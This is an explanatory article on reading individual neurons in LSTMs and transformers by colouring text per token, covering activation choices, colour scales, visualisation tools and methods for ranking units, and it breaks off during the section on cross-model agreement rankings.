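# Interpreting single neurons in sequence models by highlighting their activation on each token

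## What a unit is and what coloured text shows

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Training determines what each number stands for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Per-token highlighting is one of the simplest ways to do this. A researcher picks one number in the list and colours every word in a text by that number's value at that word. If the coloured words have something obvious in common, such as all being past-tense verbs, the researcher has a first guess at what this part of the model responds to.

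A well-known example comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a study of translation systems and language models. The highlighted sentence, about thirty words and punctuation marks long, concerns Security Council resolutions and the Houthis' rejection of one of them. Its colour shifts from red (strongly negative values) at the start, through white (values near zero) in the middle, to blue (strongly positive values) at the end. Dalvi and colleagues interpret the unit as tracking position in the sentence. The colours don't match grammar or topic. The word "resolution" appears twice in the first half and again as the last word, and a unit that responded to the word itself would colour all three alike.

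### Tokens, activations and units

Before a model can process a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, the pieces that the model takes in one at a time. A token can be a single character. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) describes a model of *War and Peace* with a vocabulary of 87 characters. In the Security Council example, the colours go on whole words. Most current models use a mixture of words and fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, then computes further vectors for that token, layer after layer.

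Dalvi and colleagues write zᵢⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of the i-th token. A unit is one numbered place j in the vector, followed from token to token through the sentence, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j on token i. A highlighted sentence is a plot of z₁ⱼ, z₂ⱼ and so on up to zₙⱼ, with colour in place of height. The position unit is number 1903 of about 2,000 (two layers, two reading directions, 500 numbers each), so the plot leaves out practically everything else the model computed about those tokens.

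Many papers call a unit a "neuron", but they mean different things by it. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component as a neuron, so each layer of the transformer BERT base has 768 neurons in its output and another 64 in each attention head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the word only for values that come straight out of a nonlinear function and call all the others units or dimensions. The narrower usage has a mathematical reason, which is easy to see in the transformer.

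### Units in an LSTM

The classic highlighted examples come from recurrent networks, which work through a text token by token and carry a memory forward. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its units has two values at every step: a memory cell c, and an output h, which the rest of the network sees. At step t the network takes the input xₜ and its own previous outputs hₜ₋₁ and computes four numbers for the unit, each with its own learned weights. Three are gates, i, f and o, which a squashing function keeps between 0 and 1. The fourth, g, is a candidate value between −1 and 1. Then

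cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate g is added. The output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the output, after tanh has squeezed it to between −1 and 1. While f is 1 and i is 0, the cell holds its value unchanged, which is how such a unit can mark something that began many words earlier. But small departures from 1 compound quickly. A forget gate at 0.99 leaves about 37% of a value after 100 steps, and a gate at 0.9 leaves almost nothing.

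A unit can also hold a value in memory that barely appears in its output. Suppose c is 2 and the output gate is at 0.1. Then tanh(c) is 0.96 and h is just under 0.1, so the token looks saturated if the text is coloured by tanh(c) and nearly blank if it is coloured by h. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by tanh(c) and found cells that follow quotation marks and line length. They also measured the gates and found several cells whose forget gate was above 0.9 almost all the time, but none whose output gate was consistently open or consistently shut. The two colourings will therefore differ somewhere for practically any unit, so a reader needs to know which value the colours represent.

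### Units in a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and a transformer has no memory cell that passes from one token to the next. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Leaving out a normalising step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

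Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens it can attend to, uses them to average those tokens' linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

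A feed-forward layer consists of many neurons that work in parallel. In the older design, each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. Its activation is n = g(x · w_in), where x is the residual stream at that token and g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds n × w_out to the stream. w_in is a pattern, n measures how strongly that pattern is present, and w_out is what the neuron adds when the pattern is present. All the neurons' contributions go into the same running sum. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to attribute later behaviour to any one neuron.

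Newer models mostly use gated neurons. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted variant is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. A gated neuron has a second input vector, w_gate. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives its activation as Swish(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in), where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. One colour is enough to highlight a ReLU neuron, because its activation is never negative. A gated neuron needs two, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two colours do not necessarily mean related things.

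It is tempting to highlight the coordinates of the residual stream in the same way, but they are a weaker choice. Ferrando and colleagues give the argument for a network of two matrices, which computes xW₁W₂. Insert any rotation O and its inverse, to get xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, and the output is the same, while every number in the middle vector has changed. The individual coordinates in the middle are thus an accident of one solution among many. A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately blocks the trick, because a rotation no longer passes through it unharmed. Barez and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis; MLP neurons have one and the residual stream does not. (The gates of an LSTM also act on each number separately, so the argument favours the old recurrent units too.)

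Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many MLP neurons as coordinates of the same layers' outputs, where the final matrix has mixed the neurons together.

### What a unit can depend on at a given word

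An ordinary language model predicts the next token, so that token must not be part of its input. In an LSTM of this kind, the activation at step t depends only on the inputs up to t. The transformers behind today's chatbots have the same restriction, since each attention head uses only the current and earlier positions. A translation encoder doesn't have to predict the source sentence, so it can use all of it. Dalvi and colleagues' encoder ran in both directions, so a word's vector could depend on the words before and after it. BERT also uses context from both sides.

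This limits which labels make sense. At the token "her" in "I saw her brother", a left-to-right model has the same information as it would in "I saw her", so none of its units can distinguish the possessive from the object pronoun there. A unit labelled "possessive" could at best reflect how likely a possessive is. Similarly, counting words from the start of a sentence needs only the left context, but a left-to-right model can only estimate whether a word is near the end, because that depends on how much is still to come. Even in a two-directional encoder, each unit in the lowest layer belongs to one direction and depends on one side of the sentence, although the vector as a whole covers both.

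### One unit or many

A sentence coloured by one unit's activation suggests that this unit alone represents a property. If the model uses localised coding, it does, and the property can be read from that unit's activation. If the model uses distributed coding, many units each carry a little information about the property, and little can be read from any one of them. The idea of distributed representations goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in the 1980s.

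Looking at the coloured text isn't enough to decide between the two, so researchers usually use a probe. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, runs it over text in which every word has a label (noun, verb and so on), and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If it succeeds on new text, the activations contain information about the labelled property. A linear classifier also gives every unit a weight, and its predictions depend more on the units with large weights.

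With such a probe, Dalvi and colleagues found both kinds of coding. They counted the units that together made up a quarter of the probe's weight for a label. This took a couple of units for the names of months, fewer than ten for the end-of-sentence mark, and several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The counts depend on the cut-off of a quarter, but the order is plausible because months, unlike nouns, are a short, closed list. They also trained new probes on subsets of units. For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe reached 93.5% accuracy with all the units, 89.1% with the top-ranked tenth and still 80.6% with the bottom tenth, so even the units that looked least relevant held a good deal of information about part of speech. However, giving every word its most frequent tag, with no neural network, scored 91.6%, so much of what a probe finds may be little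 more than the identity of the word.

The most useful recent evidence for transformers comes from Arora and colleagues, who used a better method of scoring neurons. They found that about 200 of Llama's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the right verb form, with every other MLP neuron held at its average value. Agreement is thus concentrated in a remarkably small share of the neurons, but a researcher who coloured text by any one of the 200 would see only a small part of how the model handles it. "Localised" and "distributed" are therefore better understood as two ends of a range.

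Highlighted text can also mislead when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties. This is the reverse of distributed coding, in which one property is spread over many units. The starkest examples come from images. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on the image classifier ResNet50, in which one unit was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as widespread in language models. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share them. Barez and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic units can also arise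 when there are enough units for each property to have its own. Whatever the cause, a single highlighted sentence is a poor test for polysemanticity. If the first ResNet50 unit read text, for example, a passage about make-up would lead a reader to label it a lipstick unit and miss its response to wild boars.

Barez and colleagues describe what a straightforward case would look like. A neuron has a large positive activation whenever the token is "blue", stays close to zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. This description raises three separate questions: what the unit responds to, how well the label fits across all the text where the unit is active and all the text where it isn't, and how changing the unit's value affects the output. Coloured text is good for suggesting an answer to the first. Results on the second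 are discouraging. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports explanations that correlated at 0.8 or better with the activations of just over 1,000 neurons, but did not capture the behaviour of the vast majority.

Coloured text doesn't show whether the model uses a unit, because a vector can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, cite a translation study in which a classifier could recover tense from the encoder's vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Testing whether the model uses a unit requires changing its activation and observing the output. Arora and colleagues rescaled a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and could change the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state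 in most of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

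## Recording activations and colouring the text

To make a highlighted text, a researcher runs the text through the trained model, records the chosen unit's activation at every token, converts each activation to a colour, and prints the tokens in order with their colours. A short program does all of this. The hard part is choosing which of several numbers to record, how to handle tokens that are smaller than words, and which value to print as white. A reader can't recover these choices from the finished picture.

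Activations depend on earlier tokens, so an excerpt should go through the model together with the text before it. If an LSTM starts with an empty memory halfway through a quotation, a unit that tracks quotations has no record of the opening mark. The colouring can also easily be off by one token. A language model computes the activation at step t after reading token t, and uses it to predict token t+1. The colour normally goes on token t. A program that puts it on token t+1 will make a unit that responds to "the" look like a unit for nouns and adjectives.

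### The character models of 2015

Karpathy and colleagues made this kind of picture famous. They trained networks to predict the next character in either *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of almost entirely plain English, or the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters full of brackets, comments and indentation. The networks had one to three layers, and the single-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells. They took the best LSTM for each text and coloured the characters by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1.

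Some of the cells work like switches. One turns on inside quotation marks, another inside the parentheses of an "if" statement, and others inside strings or comments. In other cells, the activation changes gradually. A cell in the *War and Peace* model starts each line at a high value and decays with each character until the next line break, so it tracks line length. A cell in the Linux model activates more strongly as the code is indented more deeply.

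The quotation cell holds its value through a passage of about 230 characters, which is surprising given how the network was trained. Training traces each prediction error back through the steps that led to it and adjusts the weights. Karpathy and colleagues cut this off after 100 characters, so an error at the end of a 230-character quotation could not directly train the network to remember the beginning. *Lecture 11* (Farhadi and Kusupati, 2023), from a university course, describes the usual arrangement, in which the network carries its memory from one chunk of text to the next and only the error signal stops at the edge. A cell can therefore hold a value for longer than the span over which errors are traced. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised. They did not test this, but it fits the LSTM equations. The same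 weights apply at every step, so a cell that keeps its value from step 98 to step 99 can do the same from step 198 to step 199.

Karpathy and colleagues also compared their LSTMs with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from only the 20 before it. The LSTMs had a lower average error per character, 1.08 against 1.20 on *War and Peace* and 0.84 against 0.89 on Linux. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters, so the previous break is usually too far back for the 20-gram model to use. The network as a whole therefore has information about the length of the current line. This fits the highlighted text, in which one cell appears to track line length, but the comparison can't show that the information is in that cell rather than in many others.

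Karpathy and colleagues also tested the LSTM on closing braces in the Linux code, grouping the braces by distance from the matching opening brace. The LSTM barely beat the 20-gram model when the distance was under 20 characters, gained a lot up to about 60, and then slowly lost its advantage. Someone who had seen only the steady 230-character passage would probably have expected more reliable long-range memory, although that passage involved quotation marks rather than braces.

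The sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary, so blue and red don't mean "on" and "off". If the weights that produce the candidate g change sign, the cell holds −c instead of c, and its output changes sign too, since tanh(−c) = −tanh(c). If every weight that reads this output also changes sign, the network makes exactly the same predictions, but red and blue are swapped in the highlighted text. Readers can still use the contrast between the inside of the quotation and the outside.

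### Which number to record

For an LSTM, the value recorded is usually the memory c, its squeezed version tanh(c), or the output h. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built a viewer, *LSTMVis*, that can show the memory, the output or the gates, and they found the memory easier to work with. A likely reason is that the output gate can hide a value that the memory still holds. In the upper layers of Karpathy and colleagues' networks, many gates were close to either 0 or 1, so text coloured by h would look much like text coloured by tanh(c) with some characters blanked out. Gates in the lowest layer were mostly in between, so the colour would fade by a different amount at each character.

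Raw c and tanh(c) can also differ. If c rises from 3 to 6, tanh(c) goes from 0.995 to 0.99999, a difference too small to see in colour. A cell that keeps counting past 3 would therefore appear to stay fully on. Raw c would show the counting, but the rest of the network receives c only after tanh has squeezed it.

In a transformer's MLP, the equivalent choice is whether to record before or after the nonlinear function. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −4 at one token and −0.1 at another. Both values become zero after the ReLU, so recording before it is useful for finding tokens that almost activate the neuron, like the second one here. But the neuron passes on the value after the ReLU, so that value is the better choice for a claim about what the neuron does in the model.

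It matters even more whether the number comes from an MLP neuron or from the residual stream. A example with two coordinates illustrates the argument about rotated matrices. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to the stream at verbs and (0, 1) at nouns, and a later neuron detects verbs with the input vector (1, 0). The product of this vector with the stream is 1 at verbs and 0 at nouns. If we rotate all these vectors by 45 degrees, the layer adds (0.71, 0.71) at verbs and (−0.71, 0.71) at nouns, and the neuron's input vector becomes (0.71, 0.71). The products are still 1 and 0, so the model behaves as before. But the first coordinate, which used to colour only verbs, now gives verbs and nouns opposite colours, and the second, which used to colour only nouns, gives both the same colour. Two researchers could therefore label the same coordinate differently in two models that behave identically.

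The same rotation changes the result when applied to the inputs of two ReLU neurons. Without the rotation, a noun arrives as (0, 1), and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. With the rotation, it arrives as (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU cuts this to (0, 0.71). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), which is half verb and half noun. The rotated model computes a different function, so the axes of the MLP neurons are part of the function that the model learned. However, doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its output vector changes nothing. The relative sizes of a neuron's activations across tokens are therefore meaningful, but their absolute sizes can't be compared with another neuron's.

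Trained models don't quite follow the theory, however. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from the observation that individual residual-stream coordinates are special in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. Unlike plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, Adam can therefore favour the coordinate axes even if the architecture doesn't. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they confidently ruled out two other possible causes, the normalising step between layers and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

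A coordinate can be special without being readable. Caples and Neuhaus, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describe the effect as one of scale, with some coordinates taking far larger values than others. Newer evidence points towards the original theory. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared transformers that had learned the same function in separate training runs, and reports that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A single rotation matrix, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to carry learned features from one model to another. If each run had given each coordinate its own property, two runs should differ by a reshuffling of coordinates and some changes of sign, not by an arbitrary rotation. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers models no larger than Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards. Both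 findings could hold if a few coordinates are unusually large while most of what the model represents lies in directions that don't align with single coordinates. Either way, a label for a residual-stream coordinate needs more evidence than a label for an MLP neuron.

### Joining word pieces

Karpathy and colleagues could colour each character because their model read text one character at a time. When a model reads fragments of words, a researcher who wants one colour per word has to combine the neuron's activations on that word's fragments into a single number.

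Suppose a model splits "unbelievably" into "un", "believ" and "ably", and a neuron's activations on these pieces are 0.1, 0.0 and 0.9. The word's score could be the activation on the first piece (0.1), the activation on the last piece (0.9), the average (0.33) or the maximum (0.9). A model that reads from left to right has seen the whole word only when it reaches the last piece, so the last piece is the sensible choice for a label such as "adverb". The average makes a neuron that responds to word endings look weak on long words. The maximum tends to overstate activity on long words, because a word with five pieces has five chances of a high value. For gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, the average can be badly wrong. Activations of +0.8 and −0.7 average to 0.05, so a word on which the neuron was very active comes out nearly white.

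Joining punctuation to neighbouring words can also mislead the reader. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models, has a page showing ten text snippets in which a unit's activation peaks at a quotation mark, with peak values from 13.34 to 18.08. The snippets include the song title "Begin Again" and a complaint about climate "scientists". If a program joined each mark to the nearest word, the colour would spread to "Begin" and "scientists", and the reader might conclude that the unit responds to song titles and sarcasm. It is safer to colour the pieces separately and join them only when comparing activations with labels that apply to whole words.

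### The colour scale

The last choice is how to turn activations into colours, since different scales can make the same activations look very different. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.62, 0.55, 0.60, 0.58, 0.91 and 0.57 on the six tokens of a sentence. The table gives the colour strength, as a percentage of full colour, on three scales. The zero-centred scale reaches full colour at 1. The mean-centred scale subtracts the sentence's average, 0.638, and reaches full colour at the largest difference from that average. The stretched scale runs from the sentence's minimum to its maximum.

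| Token | Activation | Centred on zero | Centred on the mean | Stretched from minimum to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 62% | −7% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 55% | −33% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 60% | −14% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 58% | −21% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 57% | −25% | 6% |

On the zero-centred scale the whole sentence is coloured, and a reader might conclude that the unit responds to everything, or to the topic of the sentence. The other two scales pick out the fifth token, but they seem better here only because its activation does stand out from the rest. If the fifth activation were 0.63 instead of 0.91, the activations would span a range of only 0.08, yet the stretched scale would colour the tokens at 88%, 0%, 63%, 38%, 100% and 25%. A scale that adapts to each sentence always gives some token full colour, unless every activation is identical.

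The mean-centred scale has the same weakness if its limits come from the sentence being coloured. The choice of mean also matters. If the unit averages 0.9 over a large body of text, the fifth token's activation is ordinary and the other five are unusually low. It is better to calculate the mean and standard deviation from a large sample of text and use the same scale for every sentence. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the fifth token would be less than one standard deviation above the sentence's mean, and hardly worth labelling.

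Zero is a good centre for the colour scale when it has a meaning in the model. For a ReLU neuron, it means that the neuron adds nothing, but for other units this needs checking. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted how often units in the attention layers of the language model RoBERTa take each value. Most had a symmetrical distribution around zero. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. They suggest treating the most common value as the unit's resting level, which they find by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the fullest. For the six numbers above, a resting level of about 0.58 would leave every token nearly white except the fifth. A unit with two peaks has no single resting level, so any choice of white will make one of its two usual states look like a response.

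When several units share one colour scale, those with large values are saturated and the rest look blank. This would happen in the residual stream because of the uneven coordinates that Caples and Neuhaus describe. If each unit has its own scale, they all look equally active, even those that barely vary. Karpathy and colleagues could avoid this problem because tanh(c) always lies between −1 and 1, so a given shade stood for the same number in every cell. MLP activations have no such upper limit. Printing a numbered colour bar beside the text solves most of the problem with almost no effort.

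### Viewers from LSTMVis to ConceptTracer

Activations can also be plotted as lines, which may work better than colour. Strobelt and colleagues call hue an ineffective way to show a unit's value, since people judge position more accurately, so their viewer, LSTMVis, draws each unit as a line above the words. Hundreds of lines are hard to tell apart, so the user marks a phrase, sets a threshold, and keeps only the units that are above it in that phrase. The viewer then searches a large dataset for other phrases with a similar pattern and shows them next to annotations such as parts of speech. The researcher therefore starts with a piece of text and looks for units, which is the reverse of highlighting. However, the threshold hides differences in how strongly a unit is active. At 0.3, activations of 0.31 and 0.95 both count as "on", and a unit that tracks line length looks like a switch that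 flips at some arbitrary point in the line of text.

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, objected that colouring had concentrated on a few units that happened to be easy to read, and that line plots become unmanageable with hundreds of units. In their experiments, nearly every word changed nearly every unit at least a little. Their viewer, RNNVis, shows how much each word changes each unit, Δhₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, averaged over the contexts in which the word occurs. It uses changes because the hidden-state vector starts at zero, so the final vector is the sum of all the changes. If a classifier uses only the final vector, each word's change multiplies the score for each class by its own factor. RNNVis groups related units and words, and draws the units as blocks of "memory chips" and the words as word clouds.

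Looking at a unit's changes in activation can lead to a very different interpretation than looking at its levels. A quotation cell has a high level throughout a quotation but changes only at the two marks. If the text uses the same character for both marks, the change is positive at one and negative at the other. The average change for that character could then be near zero, which would make even a very clear quotation cell seem unrelated to quotation marks. RNNVis has a detail view that would show the two groups, because it plots the whole distribution of changes for a selected word, but the user has to think to look there.

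Even a complete display may not explain what a network does. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained recurrent networks with only 15 units to compute nested sums such as ( 10 − ( 5 + 3 ) ). After reading the 3, a network might hold a running total of 2, or it might hold 8 from the inner bracket, with the 10 stored for later. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that visualisation alone was not enough to understand the networks. They trained probes for the quantities each strategy requires, and the results favoured something like the running total.

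Later tools combined the coloured text with other features. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) adds ranked lists of units, so that the user does not have to browse for interesting ones. After choosing a unit, the user sees a test text coloured by its activation and a list of the words on which it is most active. The user can also switch the unit off or change its value and see how the translation changes. The paper's example shows an end-of-sentence unit next to a position unit. The ranking saves a lot of time, but it also determines which units users look at, and the list of top words leaves out the contexts in which the unit was active.

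Neuronpedia has a page for each unit, which can include a label written by a language model, snippets with their activations, the words that the unit makes more or less likely, and the share of tokens on which it is active. The label comes first and is easy to accept without checking. One page has a label about the markup of JSON files and Jupyter notebooks. It lists the unit as active on 0.010% of tokens but shows no known activations, so a visitor has no text to check the label against. The unit promotes words such as "pcm", "nullptr" and the German "heiß", all with tiny weights and no obvious connection to notebooks.

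When Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) wrote *ConceptTracer*, Neuronpedia was still the only interactive application they knew of for exploring the insides of neural networks in this way. They note that it centres on the features of sparse autoencoders rather than the model's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. ConceptTracer examines the model's own units but does not highlight text. The user supplies a list of concepts and labels the examples each one applies to. The tool then scores how strongly each unit is associated with each concept, and what share of the unit's associations with all the listed concepts that one accounts for. It also shuffles the labels many times to see how high the scores get by chance.

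So far Knauer and colleagues have demonstrated the tool on TabPFN, a model for tables of data, using emergency-department records and diagnostic codes. Fewer than 1% of the units passed the chance test on both scores. A person scrolling through coloured text for thousands of units has no comparable protection against coincidence. But the tool can only find concepts that are on the list, and a shorter list tends to make every unit look more specialised. Mutual information, the measure of association, also has no sign, so a unit can score high whether its activation rises or falls when a patient has heart failure.

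## Choosing which units to look at

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied a version of GPT-2 medium with 98,304 MLP neurons. Even for this model, which is small by current standards, a person spending one minute per neuron would need about 41 working weeks to look at a highlighted text for each one. Published examples therefore cover a tiny selection of units, and how much they can show depends on how researchers select those units. If someone searches thousands of units for the best match to "past tense" in a short text, the unit they find will look like a past-tense unit in that text even if the match is a coincidence.

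### Browsing and simple filters

The simplest method is to browse, looking at one unit after another until one looks interesting. This can turn up units that nobody would have thought to look for. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, found a unit that was strongly active on numbers at the start of a sentence, as in numbered lists, but not on numbers elsewhere. A search for number units would probably have missed it. But when researchers browse, readers can't tell how many units they skipped before finding a good one.

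Researchers often filter units by a simple statistic. Sajjad and colleagues mention picking units that are saturated or have high or low variance, and ignoring "dead" units, whose activation is always zero. Ignoring dead units is sensible if the sample of text is large enough, but a unit that is active on 0.01% of tokens has about a 60% chance of looking dead in a sample of 5,000 tokens. Variance is a doubtful guide to importance because the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary.

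Dalvi and colleagues tried two such filters on their translation models, ranking units by variance and by distance from the mean. They compared these rankings with one based on agreement between separately trained models, a method explained below. The top 50 units had less than 10% in common. Erasing units in the order given by the simple filters also damaged the translations less than erasing them in the order given by the agreement ranking.

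### Ranking units by a labelled property

If a researcher already has a property in mind, a probe can rank the units. Dalvi and colleagues used this method to choose the units in their best-known figure, including the position unit from the Security Council sentence. For parts of speech, they started with 20,000 sentences in which an existing tagger had labelled every word. Their probe was a logistic regression classifier. It gives each label l a list of weights θₗ, one per unit, and turns the weighted sums of a word's activations zᵢ into probabilities:

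P(l | word i) = exp(θₗ · zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · zᵢ), where k runs over all the labels

Training looks for the weights that minimise

−Σᵢ log P(correct label | word i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The other two terms, together known as the elastic net, penalise large weights. The absolute-value penalty pushes most weights to zero, so only a few units stand out. But with this penalty alone, the choice between units that carry the same information can be arbitrary. Suppose two units have identical activations and their weights must sum to 1. The absolute-value penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5. The squared penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it favours sharing the weight, and both units appear in the ranking.

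If the penalties are too strong, the classifier becomes too inaccurate for its ranking to mean much. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.0% to 93.4%. With λ₁ at 0.001, accuracy was below 83%.

For a single label, the last step is to sort the units by the absolute value of their weights. The sign doesn't matter, because a strongly negative weight is as useful for finding verbs as a strongly positive one. To rank units for a whole set of labels, Dalvi and colleagues take the top units that make up a small percentage of each label's total weight, then gradually raise the percentage and add the new units to the list. Suppose units A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of the weight for verbs, and 15%, 5% and 80% for nouns. At a threshold of 50%, the list contains A for verbs and C for nouns. B is added only when the threshold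 passes 60%, although it is more useful for verbs than C is.

A unit's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. A unit whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the classifier, and the penalties discourage large weights. Sajjad and colleagues therefore recommend first rescaling each unit's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

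To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set most of the activations to zero and ran the trained classifier again. It labelled 69.8% of English words correctly with only the top 10% of the translation model's units, and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. The test is partly circular because the same classifier produced the ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the quality of a ranking from the quality of the classifier used to test it. They took three ranking methods, each in normal and reversed order, plus a random order. They tested every ranking with two kinds of classifier, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of these combinations, one kind of classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other kind did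 with its own ranking. High accuracy can therefore come from a good classifier rather than from well-chosen units.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that classifiers can do well even with randomly chosen units. They trained classifiers to tell whether a word had a given part of speech, using 30 of the 768 units in a layer of BERT. Average accuracy was 95% with units chosen by the best ranking method and 81% with random units, compared with about 50% for guessing. With 100 units, the accuracies were 98% and 92%.

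Antverg and Belinkov also propose Probeless, a ranking that doesn't use a classifier. For each value of a property, such as past or present, they average each unit's activation over all the words with that value. If q(z) is the average for value z, the unit's score is the sum of |q(z) − q(z′)| over all pairs of values. With two values, the score is the absolute difference between two averages, which is easy to compute and explain. But like variance, it gives higher scores to units with larger activations.

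Fan and colleagues found that Probeless shared 66% of its top units with the method of Dalvi and colleagues in one comparison on BERT, compared with under 3% for a random selection. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods work quite differently. But a classifier with only the squared penalty shared at most 29% of its top units with any other method. A list of the top units for nouns is therefore incomplete without the name of the ranking method.

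### Ranking units by agreement between models

Bau and colleagues rank units without using any labels. They assume that if separately trained models develop similar units, those units are probably important. To test this, they trained 18 models, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and copying English. They trained the three models for each task on different sentences, then compared the 500 units in the top layer of each encoder.

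Let xᵢᵐ stand for the activations of unit i in model m over all the words in a text, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation. This is 1 if two units rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The first ranking, MaxCorr, scores a unit by its best match in any other model:

MaxCorr(xᵢᵐ) = max over m′ ≠ m and j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|

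The second, MinCorr, finds the unit's best match in each of the other models and takes the lowest of these correlations:

MinCorr(xᵢᵐ) = min over m′ ≠ m of [max over j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|]

Suppose one unit has best matches of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 in three other models, while another has 0.6 in all three. MaxCorr ranks the first unit higher, 0.9 to 0.6, and MinCorr ranks the second higher, 0.6 to 0.2. MaxCorr can therefore favor a unit even when only some models use the property it captures, which MinCorr rules out by requiring a match in every model.

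Dalvi and colleagues' cross-model ranking is nearly the same as MaxCorr, but their formula omits the absolute value, so it could miss good matches because the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. For example, Bau and colleagues found a tense unit in an English–Arabic model whose strongest correlation, −0.69, was with a unit in an English–French model.

The third ranking, LinReg, uses linear regression to predict a unit's activation from all the units of another model at once:

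predicted xᵢᵐ = a + Σⱼ bⱼ xⱼᵐ′

One method predicts each unit's activation from the units of another model, then ranks the units by the mean squared error of the prediction, smallest first. A unit can rank high even if no single unit in the other model resembles it, as long as several of them together contain the same information. However, a unit that barely varies will always have a small error unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

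The fourth, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), drops single units altogether. It first reduces each model's activations to the principal components that account for 99% of their variance. It then looks for a weighted sum w of one model's components and a weighted sum v of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible:

max over w and v of ρ(w · xᵐ, v · xᵐ′)

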